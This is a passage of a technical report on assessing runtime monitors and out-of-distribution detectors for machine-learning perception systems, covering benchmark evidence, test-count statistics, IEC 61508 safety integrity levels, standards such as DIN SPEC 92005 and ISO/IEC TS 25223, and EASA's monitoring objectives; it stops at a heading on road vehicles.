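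For the warehouse, a freshly painted floor would be of the first kind and a crouching worker of the second.

A detector with a poor AUROC can also be useful for rejecting inputs. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, OOD detectors often did little better than chance at telling familiar from unfamiliar materials, but rejecting the inputs with the highest scores still reduced the prediction error. On the study's scale for this reduction, 0 is equivalent to random rejection and 1 to always rejecting the largest errors first. Every detector had a median above 0, though the weakest averaged only 0.14. A maker who discarded such a detector because of its AUROC might lose a useful reject option.

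*Better than Average* (2026) found a similar split for models that label every pixel of an image. One method of combining the pixels' uncertainties into a single score ranked low for OOD detection but did well at finding failed results, especially on two datasets where the errors clustered around uncertain object edges.

In medical imaging, a monitor may have to reject many images to keep risk low. *MARVEL* (2026) plots risk-coverage curves for three image collections. On one of them, RFMiD, the risk stayed near zero up to about 50% coverage for most kinds of unfamiliar image, but only up to about 30% for corrupted images and for categories missing from training. To judge such a curve, an assessor also needs to know what share of the test images are unfamiliar. If half are unfamiliar and each counts as an error when accepted, even a perfect detector cannot keep the risk at zero beyond 50%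 coverage.

Some methods predict a model's accuracy on a whole new dataset instead of judging single inputs. A maker could use one to decide whether the vehicle is ready for a new customer's warehouse. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, with 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on some kinds of change, such as artificial corruptions, but not on all complex real ones. Success with artificial fog is therefore weak evidence that a method will predict accuracy well in a real cold store. The vehicle also could not use a prediction for the whole site, even an accurate one, to decide which image to reject.

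### How far benchmark results carry over

Most public benchmarks use photographs that have little to do with warehouses or X-rays. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which proposes a new detector, reports AUROC and FPR95 on benchmarks built around CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. Such results let researchers compare methods under the same conditions. They show that a method can work, but a maker who cites them has not shown that its own monitor works with its own network.

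In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) show how much a detector's performance depends on the network. They trained or collected 56 versions of the same type of network, all for ImageNet but with different training methods, and tested 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images. No detector was best for every network.

They also tested the common belief that a more accurate network makes OOD detection easier. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version (a rank correlation of 0.38), then declined slightly beyond that point (−0.08). Some training methods that raise accuracy appear to make the network's internal values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. A detector's benchmark result on a standard network may therefore not hold after the maker improves the network's accuracy.

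Training affected detectors built on the network's confidence differently from those built on its internal values. Some detectors performed much worse on the most accurate networks, while others barely declined. This is another reason to test the chosen detector on the exact version of the network the maker will ship.

### Is OOD detection the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fix the usual detectors, because these detectors do not measure what an assessor wants to know, which is whether an image comes from outside the training conditions. Detectors based on the network's internal values measure only whether those values are unusual, and detectors based on its confidence measure only how uncertain its choice of label is.

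Training rewards a network only for learning features that help with its task. Li, Lu and colleagues trained one to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its internal values for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a distance-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. By the same reasoning, a network trained only to tell people from racks may never learn the features that would distinguish an unfamiliar vehicle from either.

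Detectors based on confidence also failed to reject more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones. A network can also have low confidence on a familiar image, for instance when a photograph shows several objects and more than one label is correct.

They tested the obvious remedies as well:

- **Larger networks** improved slowly. Even the largest one left an error of over 5% that no detector reading its internal values could remove.
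- **Training on examples of unfamiliar images** improved detection on most benchmarks. But it cut accuracy by over 10% on images that had changed in style or quality and still showed known objects.
- **An extra "anything else" category** worked only for inputs close to the examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters or mice.

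The loss of accuracy matters most for the vehicle. Training the network to be unsure in fog may make it worse at detecting people there. Li, Lu and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide whether the model should handle a change or flag it.

Guérin and colleagues conclude, more practically, that monitors should be judged by the errors they remove. They call an input "out of model scope" if the network gets it wrong. Anyone with labelled test images can count such inputs, but which inputs are "unfamiliar" is a matter of opinion. In one of their examples, making CIFAR-10 images progressively brighter cut a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but these figures don't show when the images became out-of-distribution. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to choose thresholds, adopts the same approach for the same reason.

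A maker who uses the term "out of model scope" should define it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to inputs that fail to activate the internal features the network relies on, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. Whether an input meets this definition depends on how the network works, so counting wrong results would not be enough to test it.

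Defenders of OOD detection reply that the two kinds of monitor catch different failures. Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet, who co-wrote the 2022 criticism, also worked with Dario on the runway experiment, which keeps a separate role for OOD monitors. On ordinary images, the image-property monitor and the internal monitor together removed errors on 7.1% of all images, a little less than the sum of what each removed alone. Under medium artificial "frosted blur", the network was wrong on 38.6% of images. The monitors removed errors on 6.0% and 6.2% of images separately and 11.2% together. They complemented each other well, but errors remained on more than a quarter of all images.

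The image-property monitor performs best on strongly corrupted images. On images with a medium increase in brightness, the network was wrong 45.1% of the time. The image-property monitor missed errors on only 0.5% of all images, while the internal monitor missed them on 32.3%. A monitor that depends on the network's internals can fail when the corruption disrupts those internals too. However, the image-property monitor rejected about 98% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider high rejection rates acceptable for such rare conditions, which may be true for a vehicle that can wait but not for an aircraft about to land.

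Judging monitors by errors alone also has a limit, because evaluators can count errors only on images that somebody has collected and labelled. A monitor could score well without being tested in fog if nobody has collected foggy images. An OOD monitor is a precaution against such gaps, although the critics are right that it may not recognise the images that fall into them.

Using both kinds of score may be most sensible. Li, Sha and colleagues give each input an OOD score and a confidence score, and the system accepts a result only if both pass their thresholds. In tests on OpenOOD, a common benchmark, this was substantially more reliable than using a single score. The OOD score helped a lot with images very different from the training images but only marginally with similar ones, which are harder and often more dangerous. The method's summary score is based on the best pair of thresholds,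 so a maker would need to test a fixed pair on new images to show how it performs.

An assessor can mostly settle the dispute by matching the evidence to the claim. If the maker claims that the monitor makes the vehicle safer, the main evidence should be the errors that remain at the threshold in use, listed by condition and reported with coverage. A detection rate supports the narrower claim that the monitor recognises certain unfamiliar conditions, but even a high rate cannot show on its own that the vehicle is safer.

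### DIN SPEC 92005

Germany already has a 46-page document on this subject, DIN SPEC 92005, *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), which DIN offers for free. According to the AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry of the same name (2024), a consortium developed and approved the text, so it represents the agreement of the organisations involved and not the wider consensus behind a full national standard.

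According to its contents page, Clause 7 sets out the requirements and recommendations under 12 headings, including statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence, situational awareness and integration into the wider system. The separate heading for overconfidence is welcome because calibration error does not distinguish too much confidence from too little. An assessor who receives a claim of conformity should check whether the text under each heading sets a requirement or only a recommendation.

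Runtime monitoring and OOD detection appear in Clause 5, which describes applications, but no heading in Clause 7 mentions detection rate, coverage or selective risk. The metrics in Annex B concern calibration, and the annex is informative, so it sets no requirements. A manufacturer could probably satisfy much of the document with good calibration results without showing how many errors its monitor rejects.

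Fraunhofer IESE's article *DIN SPEC 92005* adds that the specification shows how to implement its requirements with methods such as uncertainty wrappers. The German research institute has published research on wrappers for years, and the consortium's deputy chairman, Michael Kläs, came from the institute. He recommends the specification but admits to being "certainly somewhat biased". An assessor can accept the examples as competent engineering without treating wrappers as the preferred method.

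### ISO/IEC TS 25223

The international project, ISO/IEC TS 25223, looks much like an extension of the German DIN SPEC 92005 to AI systems in general. Like the German text, the proposal that BSI published for comment has terminology in Clause 3, applications in Clause 5, methods in Clause 6, guidance and requirements in Clause 7, and use cases in Annex C. The 12 German headings are therefore a reasonable guide to what the international requirements may cover, though the committee can change any of them.

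The proposal gives runtime monitoring as one reason for the project. Training data often cannot represent the whole intended domain of use, it says, so a deployed system will meet situations its developers did not cover well enough. Good uncertainty estimates can support better monitoring, but according to the proposal, none of TR 5469, the TS 22440 project or the three parts of the ISO/IEC 24029 series considers uncertainty quantification in detail. The planned document is to contain requirements partly because of "the need of objectively verifiable criteria".

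Those criteria are not yet public. The French catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Recommandations et exigences pour la quantification de l'incertitude dans les systèmes d'IA* describes an approved project for which a working group has prepared a draft. The scope covers methods for quantifying uncertainty at every stage of a system's life cycle, but it does not mention reject options or limits on the errors that remain. If the committee keeps the German emphasis on calibration, a maker could conform to the finished specification and still have to give the assessor the coverage and selective risk at its chosen threshold.

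## How many tests support a claim about a monitor

A monitor scores 100% if it flags every unfamiliar input it is tested on, whether there were 30 inputs or 3,000. An assessor needs to know what miss rate the tests can rule out and whether that rate is low enough for the hazard.

### The zero-miss rule

Let p be the miss rate, the chance that the monitor fails to flag an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. The chance that it flags n independent OOD inputs without a single miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1%, that chance is still 37% after 100 tests, so a clean run of 100 could easily be luck. For 95% confidence, the maker has to run enough tests to bring it down to 5%:

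(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, 299 tests without a miss support a miss rate below 1%, because ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = −2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1. A miss rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 tests. For a miss rate below p, the number of tests is roughly 3 ÷ p, or 4.6 ÷ p for 99% confidence. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, uses the same reasoning to get 458 runs for a failure rate of 1% at 99% confidence.

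The 95% means that a monitor that misses 1% or more of inputs would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a monitor that passed misses less than 1%.

Good monitors often fail under this rule. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, will miss at least one of 299 inputs about 78% of the time. This tempts makers to lower the threshold until the misses disappear. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that one may assume developers have already calibrated their system to pass. The assessor should therefore also ask for the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

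### What one miss costs

If the maker allows one miss, the chance of passing includes the runs with exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For a miss rate of 1%, the smallest n that satisfies this is 473. Two misses take 628 tests and three take 773.

The maker has to choose the number of permitted misses before testing starts. Suppose it plans 299 tests, sees one miss, runs another 174 without a miss and reports "one miss in 473". A monitor with a miss rate of exactly 1% then has two chances to pass, and passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Further extensions raise that probability. TR 5469 lists "predetermined stopping criteria" in its warehouse robot example, so an assessor has a good reason to ask for the dated test plan.

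A maker that runs more tests can tolerate more misses. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses an approximate interval around the observed failure rate. Its formula gives about 770 tests for a maker that expects a miss rate of 0.5% and wants to stay below 1%. The approximation fails when there are no misses, because the interval then has zero width even after only ten tests.

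The error rates a test plan accepts also need checking, because a plan with many tests can still have a high chance of a wrong verdict. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) calculates that testing a claimed failure rate of 5% takes 9,326 tests, with at most 513 failures. This plan accepts a 20% chance of wrongly accepting the claim and the same chance of wrongly rejecting it. It also allows failures in 5.5% of the tests, which is more than the claimed rate.

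### Thousands of frames from a few scenes

Suppose the maker films ten drives past the cold store and takes 300 images from each, and the monitor flags all 3,000. These would support a miss rate below 0.1% if they were independent tests, but images from one drive are nearly identical. If the monitor always gave the same result throughout a drive, the maker would have only ten tests, which support a miss rate below 26%.

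Real drives fall somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where N is the number of images, m the number per drive and r the correlation between results from the same drive. With r at 0.5, the 3,000 images count as about 20 tests and support a miss rate below 14%.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out the conditions for this kind of calculation. The trials must be independent, the chance of failure must stay constant, and the software must not carry information over from one trial to the next. A monitor that waits for five unusual images in a row carries information from image to image. For such software, Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything between one reset and the next as a single input.

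For the warehouse vehicle, one test would then be a complete approach to a dummy, from a fresh start to a stop or a collision. The fog, the dummy's position and the lighting should vary between approaches. At ten minutes each, 299 approaches take about 50 hours and 2,995 take about 500, so a claim of 0.1% requires a lot of testing, but not an unreasonable amount.

### Only the kinds of input in the sample

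If a monitor misses none of 299 approaches in fog, the result supports a claim about fog but not about a new grey uniform. If the maker instead spreads 300 approaches evenly over fog, glare, crouching, new uniforms and a frosted lens, and the monitor misses none, the result supports a miss rate below 1% for that mix. Each condition gets only 60 tests, which support a miss rate below 4.9% for that condition. Supporting a rate below 1% for every condition would take 299 approaches in each, or 1,495 in total, with no misses.

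*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) ties its result to a stated scope. In its example, a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany must miss fewer than 149 in 100,000 representative images to meet the safety target. The figure would not apply to Austrian streets.

Ladkin and Littlewood are stricter and require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as those on record. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The recorded inputs never contained that combination. The new application's inputs were otherwise identical but occasionally contained it, and the software failed each time.

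No maker can meet that condition for OOD inputs, because nobody knows their distribution. An assessor should therefore read "below 1%" as "below 1% for these named conditions, in these proportions".

### From a miss rate to a hazard rate

A miss rate becomes a safety figure only when the maker combines it with how often the monitor has to act:

undetected errors per hour = rate of unfamiliar inputs × chance of a model error × chance that the monitor misses that error

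Suppose the vehicle meets an unfamiliar situation once in 100 hours (0.01 per hour), the network is wrong in 30% of such situations, and the monitor misses 10% of those errors. Undetected errors then occur at a rate of 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0003 per hour, or one in about 3,300 hours.

Makers most often get the last factor wrong, because it concerns only inputs on which the network fails. If the monitor's misses coincide with the network's errors, for instance because both depend on the same internal representation, the factor could be 0.5. The rate would then be 0.0015 per hour, or one undetected error in about 670 hours.

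An assessor can check whether such figures are consistent. If the monitor misses 10 of every 100 unfamiliar inputs and the network is wrong on 30 of the same 100, the last factor can be at most one third, even if all 10 misses fall on errors. A factor of 0.5 means that the monitor misses 15 of the 30 errors, and so at least 15 of the 100 inputs. The maker's detection rate of 90% must therefore also be too high for that site.

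The factor also changes what counts as a test, because only situations where the network is wrong count. To support a figure below 10%, the maker needs 29 independent network errors, all of them flagged. If the network is wrong in 30% of unfamiliar situations, the maker must test about 97 such situations to get 29 errors.

Each of the three factors is an uncertain estimate. If the maker uses a 95% upper limit for each, the confidence that all three limits hold can be as low as 85%. To reach 95% overall, the maker could use an upper limit of about 98.3% for each, which raises the number of flagged errors required from 29 to 39.

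### The bands in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sets its safety integrity levels (SILs) differently for functions that act rarely and those that act often or continuously. The book chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the bands shown below. The last column, from Ladkin and Littlewood, gives the failure-free experience that supports each band's upper limit with 95% confidence.

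| SIL | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands or hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 or 300,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 or 3 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 or 30 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 or 300 million |

The hourly column applies to a vehicle that runs around the clock and meets an unfamiliar situation every 100 hours, because that is about 88 demands a year. The low-demand column covers no more than one demand a year, as Abrahamsen (2010) explains using the wording of an older edition of the standard. A maker might prefer that column because a miss rate of 10% appears to sit at the edge of SIL 1 there.

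In that column, 0.0003 per hour is 30 times the upper limit of SIL 1, and 0.0015 is 150 times. The network and its monitor therefore don't reach even the lowest level by themselves. The calculation also leaves out errors on familiar inputs, which should count toward the same total.

The chapter also distinguishes unavailability from missed detections, which makers can confuse. The low-demand measure in IEC 61508 concerns how much of the time a function is unavailable. A monitor that is running normally but fails to detect the fog is still available, so a good availability figure doesn't account for misses.

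### What the other layers must supply

Other protective layers bring 0.0003 below the SIL 1 limit if they fail in fewer than one in 30 of the undetected errors. For 0.0015, the fraction must be below one in 150. SIL 2 requires a fraction below one in 300 for 0.0003 and below one in 1,500 for 0.0015.

Suppose a laser scanner stops the vehicle in 99 of every 100 such cases. The remaining rate is 0.000003 per hour in the first case, which is within the SIL 1 band, and 0.000015 per hour in the second, which is above it. Whether the scanner is good enough therefore depends on whether the monitor's misses coincide with the network's errors, and on whether the scanner still stops the vehicle 99 times in 100 in fog.

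*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of slides from the 61508 Association, matches the low-demand bands to risk reduction factors of 10 to 100 for SIL 1 and 100 to 1,000 for SIL 2. On that scale the scanner would need SIL 1 in the first case and SIL 2 in the second. This is only a rough guide, because 0.0003 demands per hour is about 2.6 a year, which makes the scanner high-demand too.

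Not every undetected error harms someone, since the aisle may be empty, so the maker can include the chance that a person is in the path. The maker can't do this if the required SIL is already based on a risk analysis in which people are rarely there, because that would count their absence twice.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, give a complete worked example for driverless freight trains. Their target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, the limit for SIL 3. They conclude from the available performance data that a single learned detector cannot meet this target. Their design pairs a neural network with conventional image processing and reports an obstacle if either detects one. Three such pairs and a further voter bring the calculated rate below the target for trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres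 per hour.

The calculation multiplies the channels' failure probabilities, so it assumes that the channels fail independently. If each of two channels misses one obstacle in 100 and their failures are independent, both will miss one obstacle in 10,000. If a tenth of each channel's misses have a common cause, both will miss about one in 900. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore require a statistical test of independence. Confirming the one-in-10,000 rate directly would take about 30,000 tests without a joint miss.

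They also propose a way to look for gaps in the network that takes less effort. It sorts the images the network recognises as obstacles into classes, then draws random obstacle images until every class has turned up at least once. For ten equally common classes, this takes about 29 draws on average. If many of the images fit no class, the developers retrain the network. But the draws can include only obstacles that somebody has photographed.

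### What TR 5469 says about numbers

TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, supports most of this reasoning but sets no figures. Clause 9.3.4 links trust in a metric to the amount of data and mentions a confidence level, "e.g. 95 %", that depends on the number of test cases. It also warns that condensing results into one metric can hide safety problems.

Clause 9.4.3 distinguishes two kinds of physical test. Stopping functions are tested in repeated on-site trials to show that values such as the stopping distance stay within limits. Functions that detect people are tested on a large database whose size and coverage are "determined from target failure rates and confidence intervals". A monitor that triggers a stop needs both kinds of test, because the brakes and the fog recognition can fail separately.

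According to clause 9.5, makers who cannot prove that a core function is correct derive acceptable failure rates from the goals for the whole system. This reverses the hazard calculation, and a maker that does it first knows what to test. If the limit is 10⁻⁵ per hour and the scanner fails in one case in 100, the network and monitor may produce at most 0.001 undetected errors per hour. With 0.01 unfamiliar situations per hour and a 30% error rate, the network makes 0.003 errors per hour, so the monitor may miss up to a third of them.

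Clause 10.2.5 states that it is not possible to obtain a hard upper bound on the error rate, only a confidence interval for a given distribution of inputs, and that test data must resemble the data in use. It suggests weighting rare but harmful events in the input data by their risk rather than their frequency.

Adding difficult cases to a test set finds weaknesses faster. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* gives an example in which raising the failure rate from 1% to 30% cuts the number of runs needed from 458 to 13. But the raw miss rate from a test set with added difficult cases does not estimate the miss rate at the customer's site. Suppose half the test approaches are foggy, with 2% missed, and half involve crouching people, with 10% missed. The average miss rate is 6%, but a site with nine foggy encounters for every crouching one would have a miss rate of 2.8%. The assessor therefore needs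 to know how often each condition occurs at the site, as well as the miss rate for each.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 has a related gap. For one group of methods, it requires the organisation to set a critical probability in advance, and the network passes if the estimated probability of a violation is lower. The clause doesn't mention a confidence level. By analogy, a monitor with one miss in 150 tests would pass a 1% limit because its estimated miss rate is 0.67%, although the data are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3.1%.

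### Can a learned component have a failure probability?

Some engineers reject failure probabilities for software as meaningless because they think chance plays no part in its failures. IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic, and the vehicle's network will fail on the same foggy image every time.

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* calls this argument incorrect. The software's response to an image is fixed, but chance affects which images it receives, so its failures are a random process. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, go further, arguing that the AI itself behaves probabilistically and should use up part of the budget for random dangerous failures. They also criticise an existing proposal for a hazard-like rate, λ_AI, because it has no concise definition. TR 5469 cites their paper as an example of a comparable analysis.

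Whether failures of learned components count as systematic or random is still disputed. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) attributes both kinds of error to learned components, and treats the link between probability in machine learning and in safety engineering as an open question. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant thinks it is too early to dismiss these failures as merely systematic. The label matters because IEC 61508 controls systematic software failures mainly through the development process and would not require them to be quantified.

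Others defend the numbers as useful. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) acknowledges that failure probabilities are controversial for conventional software but describes them as a natural way to express the uncertainty of machine learning. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) add in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that safety engineering can never rule out harm, so a bound on the classification error has a well-defined place in the overall argument.

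A more moderate objection, and one that is harder to answer, is that nobody knows how the conditions that trigger failures are distributed in use, so a measured failure rate only approximates the real one (*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, 2022). *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by making that distribution an explicit part of the calculation. It combines an operational profile, which describes how often different inputs occur in use, with evidence of robustness to estimate the chance of misclassifying a random input. It also breaks the safety target for the whole system down into targets for its components.

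Their approach works for conditions that someone can name and count. A warehouse can record how often the cold-store door opens, so a miss rate in the resulting fog has a clear meaning. Schäbe (2025) notes in *Systematic Failures and Proability* that the standard definition of reliability is itself a probability "under given conditions". For conditions nobody has thought of, there is no profile to sample from, so the objection still applies. Protection against those conditions has to come from layers that don't depend on recognising them, such as a low speed limit.

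### What field records can confirm

Once vehicles are in use, their records can be used to test the claim of 0.0003 undetected errors per hour. By the shortcut from the zero-miss rule, 10,000 hours without an undetected error would support the claim with 95% confidence. Five vehicles that each run 4,000 hours a year would log that many in six months. If the claim were true, 10,000 hours would produce about three undetected errors on average. The chance of eight or more would be about 1%, so eight would overturn the claim.

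Flags are easy to count, and the count can quickly show that the maker underestimated how often unfamiliar situations occur. Undetected errors leave almost no trace, because when the network misses a person and the monitor raises no flag, the record looks like a drive through an empty aisle. Nobody has a reason to review that record unless the vehicle hits someone or the scanner intervenes.

Ladkin and Littlewood require that every failure be detected before such records are used, including failures hidden by other failures. If people notice only a fraction d of the errors, T hours without a known error support an error rate below 3 ÷ (T × d) per hour. If they notice one error in ten, the 10,000 hours without a known error support only a rate below 0.003 per hour, which is ten times the claimed rate.

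Checking random images is a slow way to raise d. At ten images a second, 100 hours produce 3.6 million images. If the only unfamiliar situation lasts 30 seconds, a random sample of 10,000 images will contain, on average, less than one image of it. The maker will find more by reviewing periods that an independent record marks as suspicious, such as when the cold-store door was open or the scanner braked without a flag. This works only if the vehicle stores unflagged images, or at least their scores, which the European logging draft doesn't clearly require.

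Reaching a SIL limit through field data alone takes far longer. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each running 4,000 hours a year, needs nine months to log the 300,000 failure-free hours in the SIL 1 row. Braband and Schäbe give 3 million hours for SIL 1 under a proven-in-use approach and note that so many hours are hard to accumulate.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a gradual alternative for aircraft. Certification at first requires only enough confidence for six months of operation with a small fleet. If no failures occur, that record supports another six months with more aircraft. A warehouse operator could likewise start with five vehicles. But the argument also relies on prior confidence that the software has no faults, which nobody could claim for a learned monitor, so the operator would need another layer of protection while accumulating failure-free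 operating hours.

### What to test again after a change

Field hours count only for the version that produced them. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* treats changed software as a new item, so a retrained network starts with zero hours. TR 5469 is less strict. In its annex, revalidation of the complete system depends on the impact of the change. It says that during development, makers should foresee likely changes and write down how they will handle each one.

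The table applies this to the vehicle. The tests are inferences, not requirements in TR 5469.

| Change | What may no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | The network's errors, the novelty scores and how often they coincide | Misses on new network errors, and false alarms |
| Higher threshold | The miss rate | All OOD tests, using saved scores where available |
| Lower threshold | The false alarm rate and the number of stops | Ordinary aisles, and places where a stop is dangerous |
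| New site | The rate and mix of unfamiliar situations | Conditions specific to the site, and its ordinary aisles |
| New camera or processor | The scores and the time to a flag | Saved scenes on the new processor or fresh ones with the new camera, and stopping distance |

If the network and monitor are unchanged, lowering the threshold cannot turn a flag into a miss, so the old limit on misses still holds. Raising the threshold can turn flags into misses, so the limit may no longer hold. If the maker saved the scores from its 299 approaches, it can apply the new threshold to them in minutes, but the result is valid only if it didn't choose the threshold using those scores.

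Moving to a new site can invalidate the hazard rate even if the software stays the same. If the next warehouse opens its cold store ten times as often, the rate of unfamiliar inputs may rise from 0.01 to 0.1 per hour, and the rate of undetected errors from 0.0003 to 0.003 per hour. With the scanner that was good enough at the first site, the hazard rate would then be 0.00003 per hour, three times the SIL 1 limit.

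ISO/IEC's draft would require a re-evaluation to repeat the original verification and validation and to document how the network and its domain have changed. It would also tie the frequency of checks in operation to the risk. The draft doesn't say whether the maker may reuse the same test inputs. After four rounds of retraining, developers will know which of the 299 approaches cause problems and may have tuned the monitor to them, so an assessor should ask for new approaches in at least the final test.

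## What aviation, road vehicles and national schemes already ask of monitors

An assessor under the AI Act can borrow some questions about a monitor from other fields, where safety specialists already ask for similar evidence. Aircraft and road vehicles, like machinery, are in Section B of the Act's Annex I, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. An assessor can't fail an X-ray classifier for missing an aviation objective, but can cite the objective to show that a request is normal practice elsewhere.

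### EASA's objectives for monitors

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the most detailed guidance on monitors. The second edition of its concept paper on machine learning, issued in March 2024, lists objectives for companies seeking product approval. The paper isn't binding, and nearly all its objectives use "should", but a company would be unwise to ignore them because EASA may refer to the paper in the review documents for a particular certification project.

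The right-hand column applies the main objectives on monitoring to the X-ray classifier and is inference.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | What an assessor could ask about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate its confidence in its output | What measurement or calculation does the confidence come from? |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the specified domain, in both range and distribution | Would it notice a child's X-ray, or a sudden rise in the share of elderly patients? |
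| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits | How can the system tell before a radiologist has read the image? |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within the specified level | What happens to a result below that level? |
| EXP-08 | Record the output of these monitors | Does the log hold every score or only the flags? |
| EXP-18 | Give users procedures for handling what the monitors report | What should a radiologist do after a flag? |
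| EXP-19 | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time to act | How long after the image does the warning appear? |

EASA treats unfamiliar inputs (EXP-05) and low confidence (EXP-07) separately, so a manufacturer can't satisfy both with one confidence threshold. EXP-05 also covers the distribution of inputs, so a monitor that checks images one at a time satisfies only part of it.

In the same paper, EASA distinguishes the domain of the learned component from that of the whole system. It expects applicants to need one or more of three measures: monitoring that detects when an input is outside either domain, functions that let the component keep working outside its own domain, and functions that keep the system safe outside the system's domain. For the warehouse vehicle, fog might be outside the network's domain but within the vehicle's, if a laser scanner can take over. A flooded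 aisle would be outside both, and the vehicle would have to stop.

According to EASA, monitoring the boundaries can be relatively simple for inputs such as tables of values but is much harder for images and text. For images and text, it suggests an "out of distribution discriminator", an idea from its work with Daedalean, a company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft. Their later joint report, *CoDANN II*, has separate sections on out-of-distribution inputs and uncertainty estimation in its safety assessment. It discusses runtime monitoring again in a case study on detecting other aircraft.

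If an applicant can't fully meet the objectives on learning and explainability, EASA allows an additional layer of protection, such as a monitor that watches the output, shuts off the AI and hands over to a traditional backup. The applicant has to include this layer in the safety assessment, which may require the layer to be independent of the AI. EASA doesn't let applicants use the layer to make up for a weak safety assessment. An assessor could likewise refuse to accept a monitor as a provider's only answer to questions about the network.

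EASA currently accepts no learned components, even well-monitored ones, at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft systems, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It also rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a learned component. In conventional avionics, engineers can sometimes split a critical function between two independent items and develop each to a lower level. An applicant who pairs a network with a learned monitor inside the same component apparently can't do this.

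Applicants define their own target values, thresholds and evaluation periods (objective SA-03), and none of these objectives specifies a detection rate. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, the applicants' performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of how often each failure occurs. The monitoring objectives still apply to all four kinds of model change that the paper considers, whereas applicants can sometimes reuse earlier evidence for other objectives.

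*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the framework for giving limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about the learned component. Defining the two domains remains a key difficulty, and this affects monitors because they can only check a boundary that someone has defined.

### The 2025 proposal

EASA is now turning its guidance into formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07. In its summary, EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains Article 15. Here a specialist regulator is trying to work out what the Act's high-risk requirements mean for real products, so the proposal is a closer precedent for an X-ray classifier than most aviation texts.

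NPA 2025-07 is still only a proposal. The concept paper was meant as a basis for the rulemaking, so EXP-04 to EXP-08 are a reasonable guide to what EASA might ask, but an assessor shouldn't cite them as if they were clauses of the NPA. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA's terms of reference include drone makers, airlines, air traffic services and training schools among the parties the rules could eventually affect.

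EASA (2026) released a proposed third edition of its guidance in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and covers advanced automation, where a person may supervise remotely or be absent. In those systems a flag can't simply go to a pilot, so the fallback has to do more by itself.

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions that authorities could ask applicants, including how they detect and manage performance degradation, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment, and whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. EASA warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

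### Road vehicles

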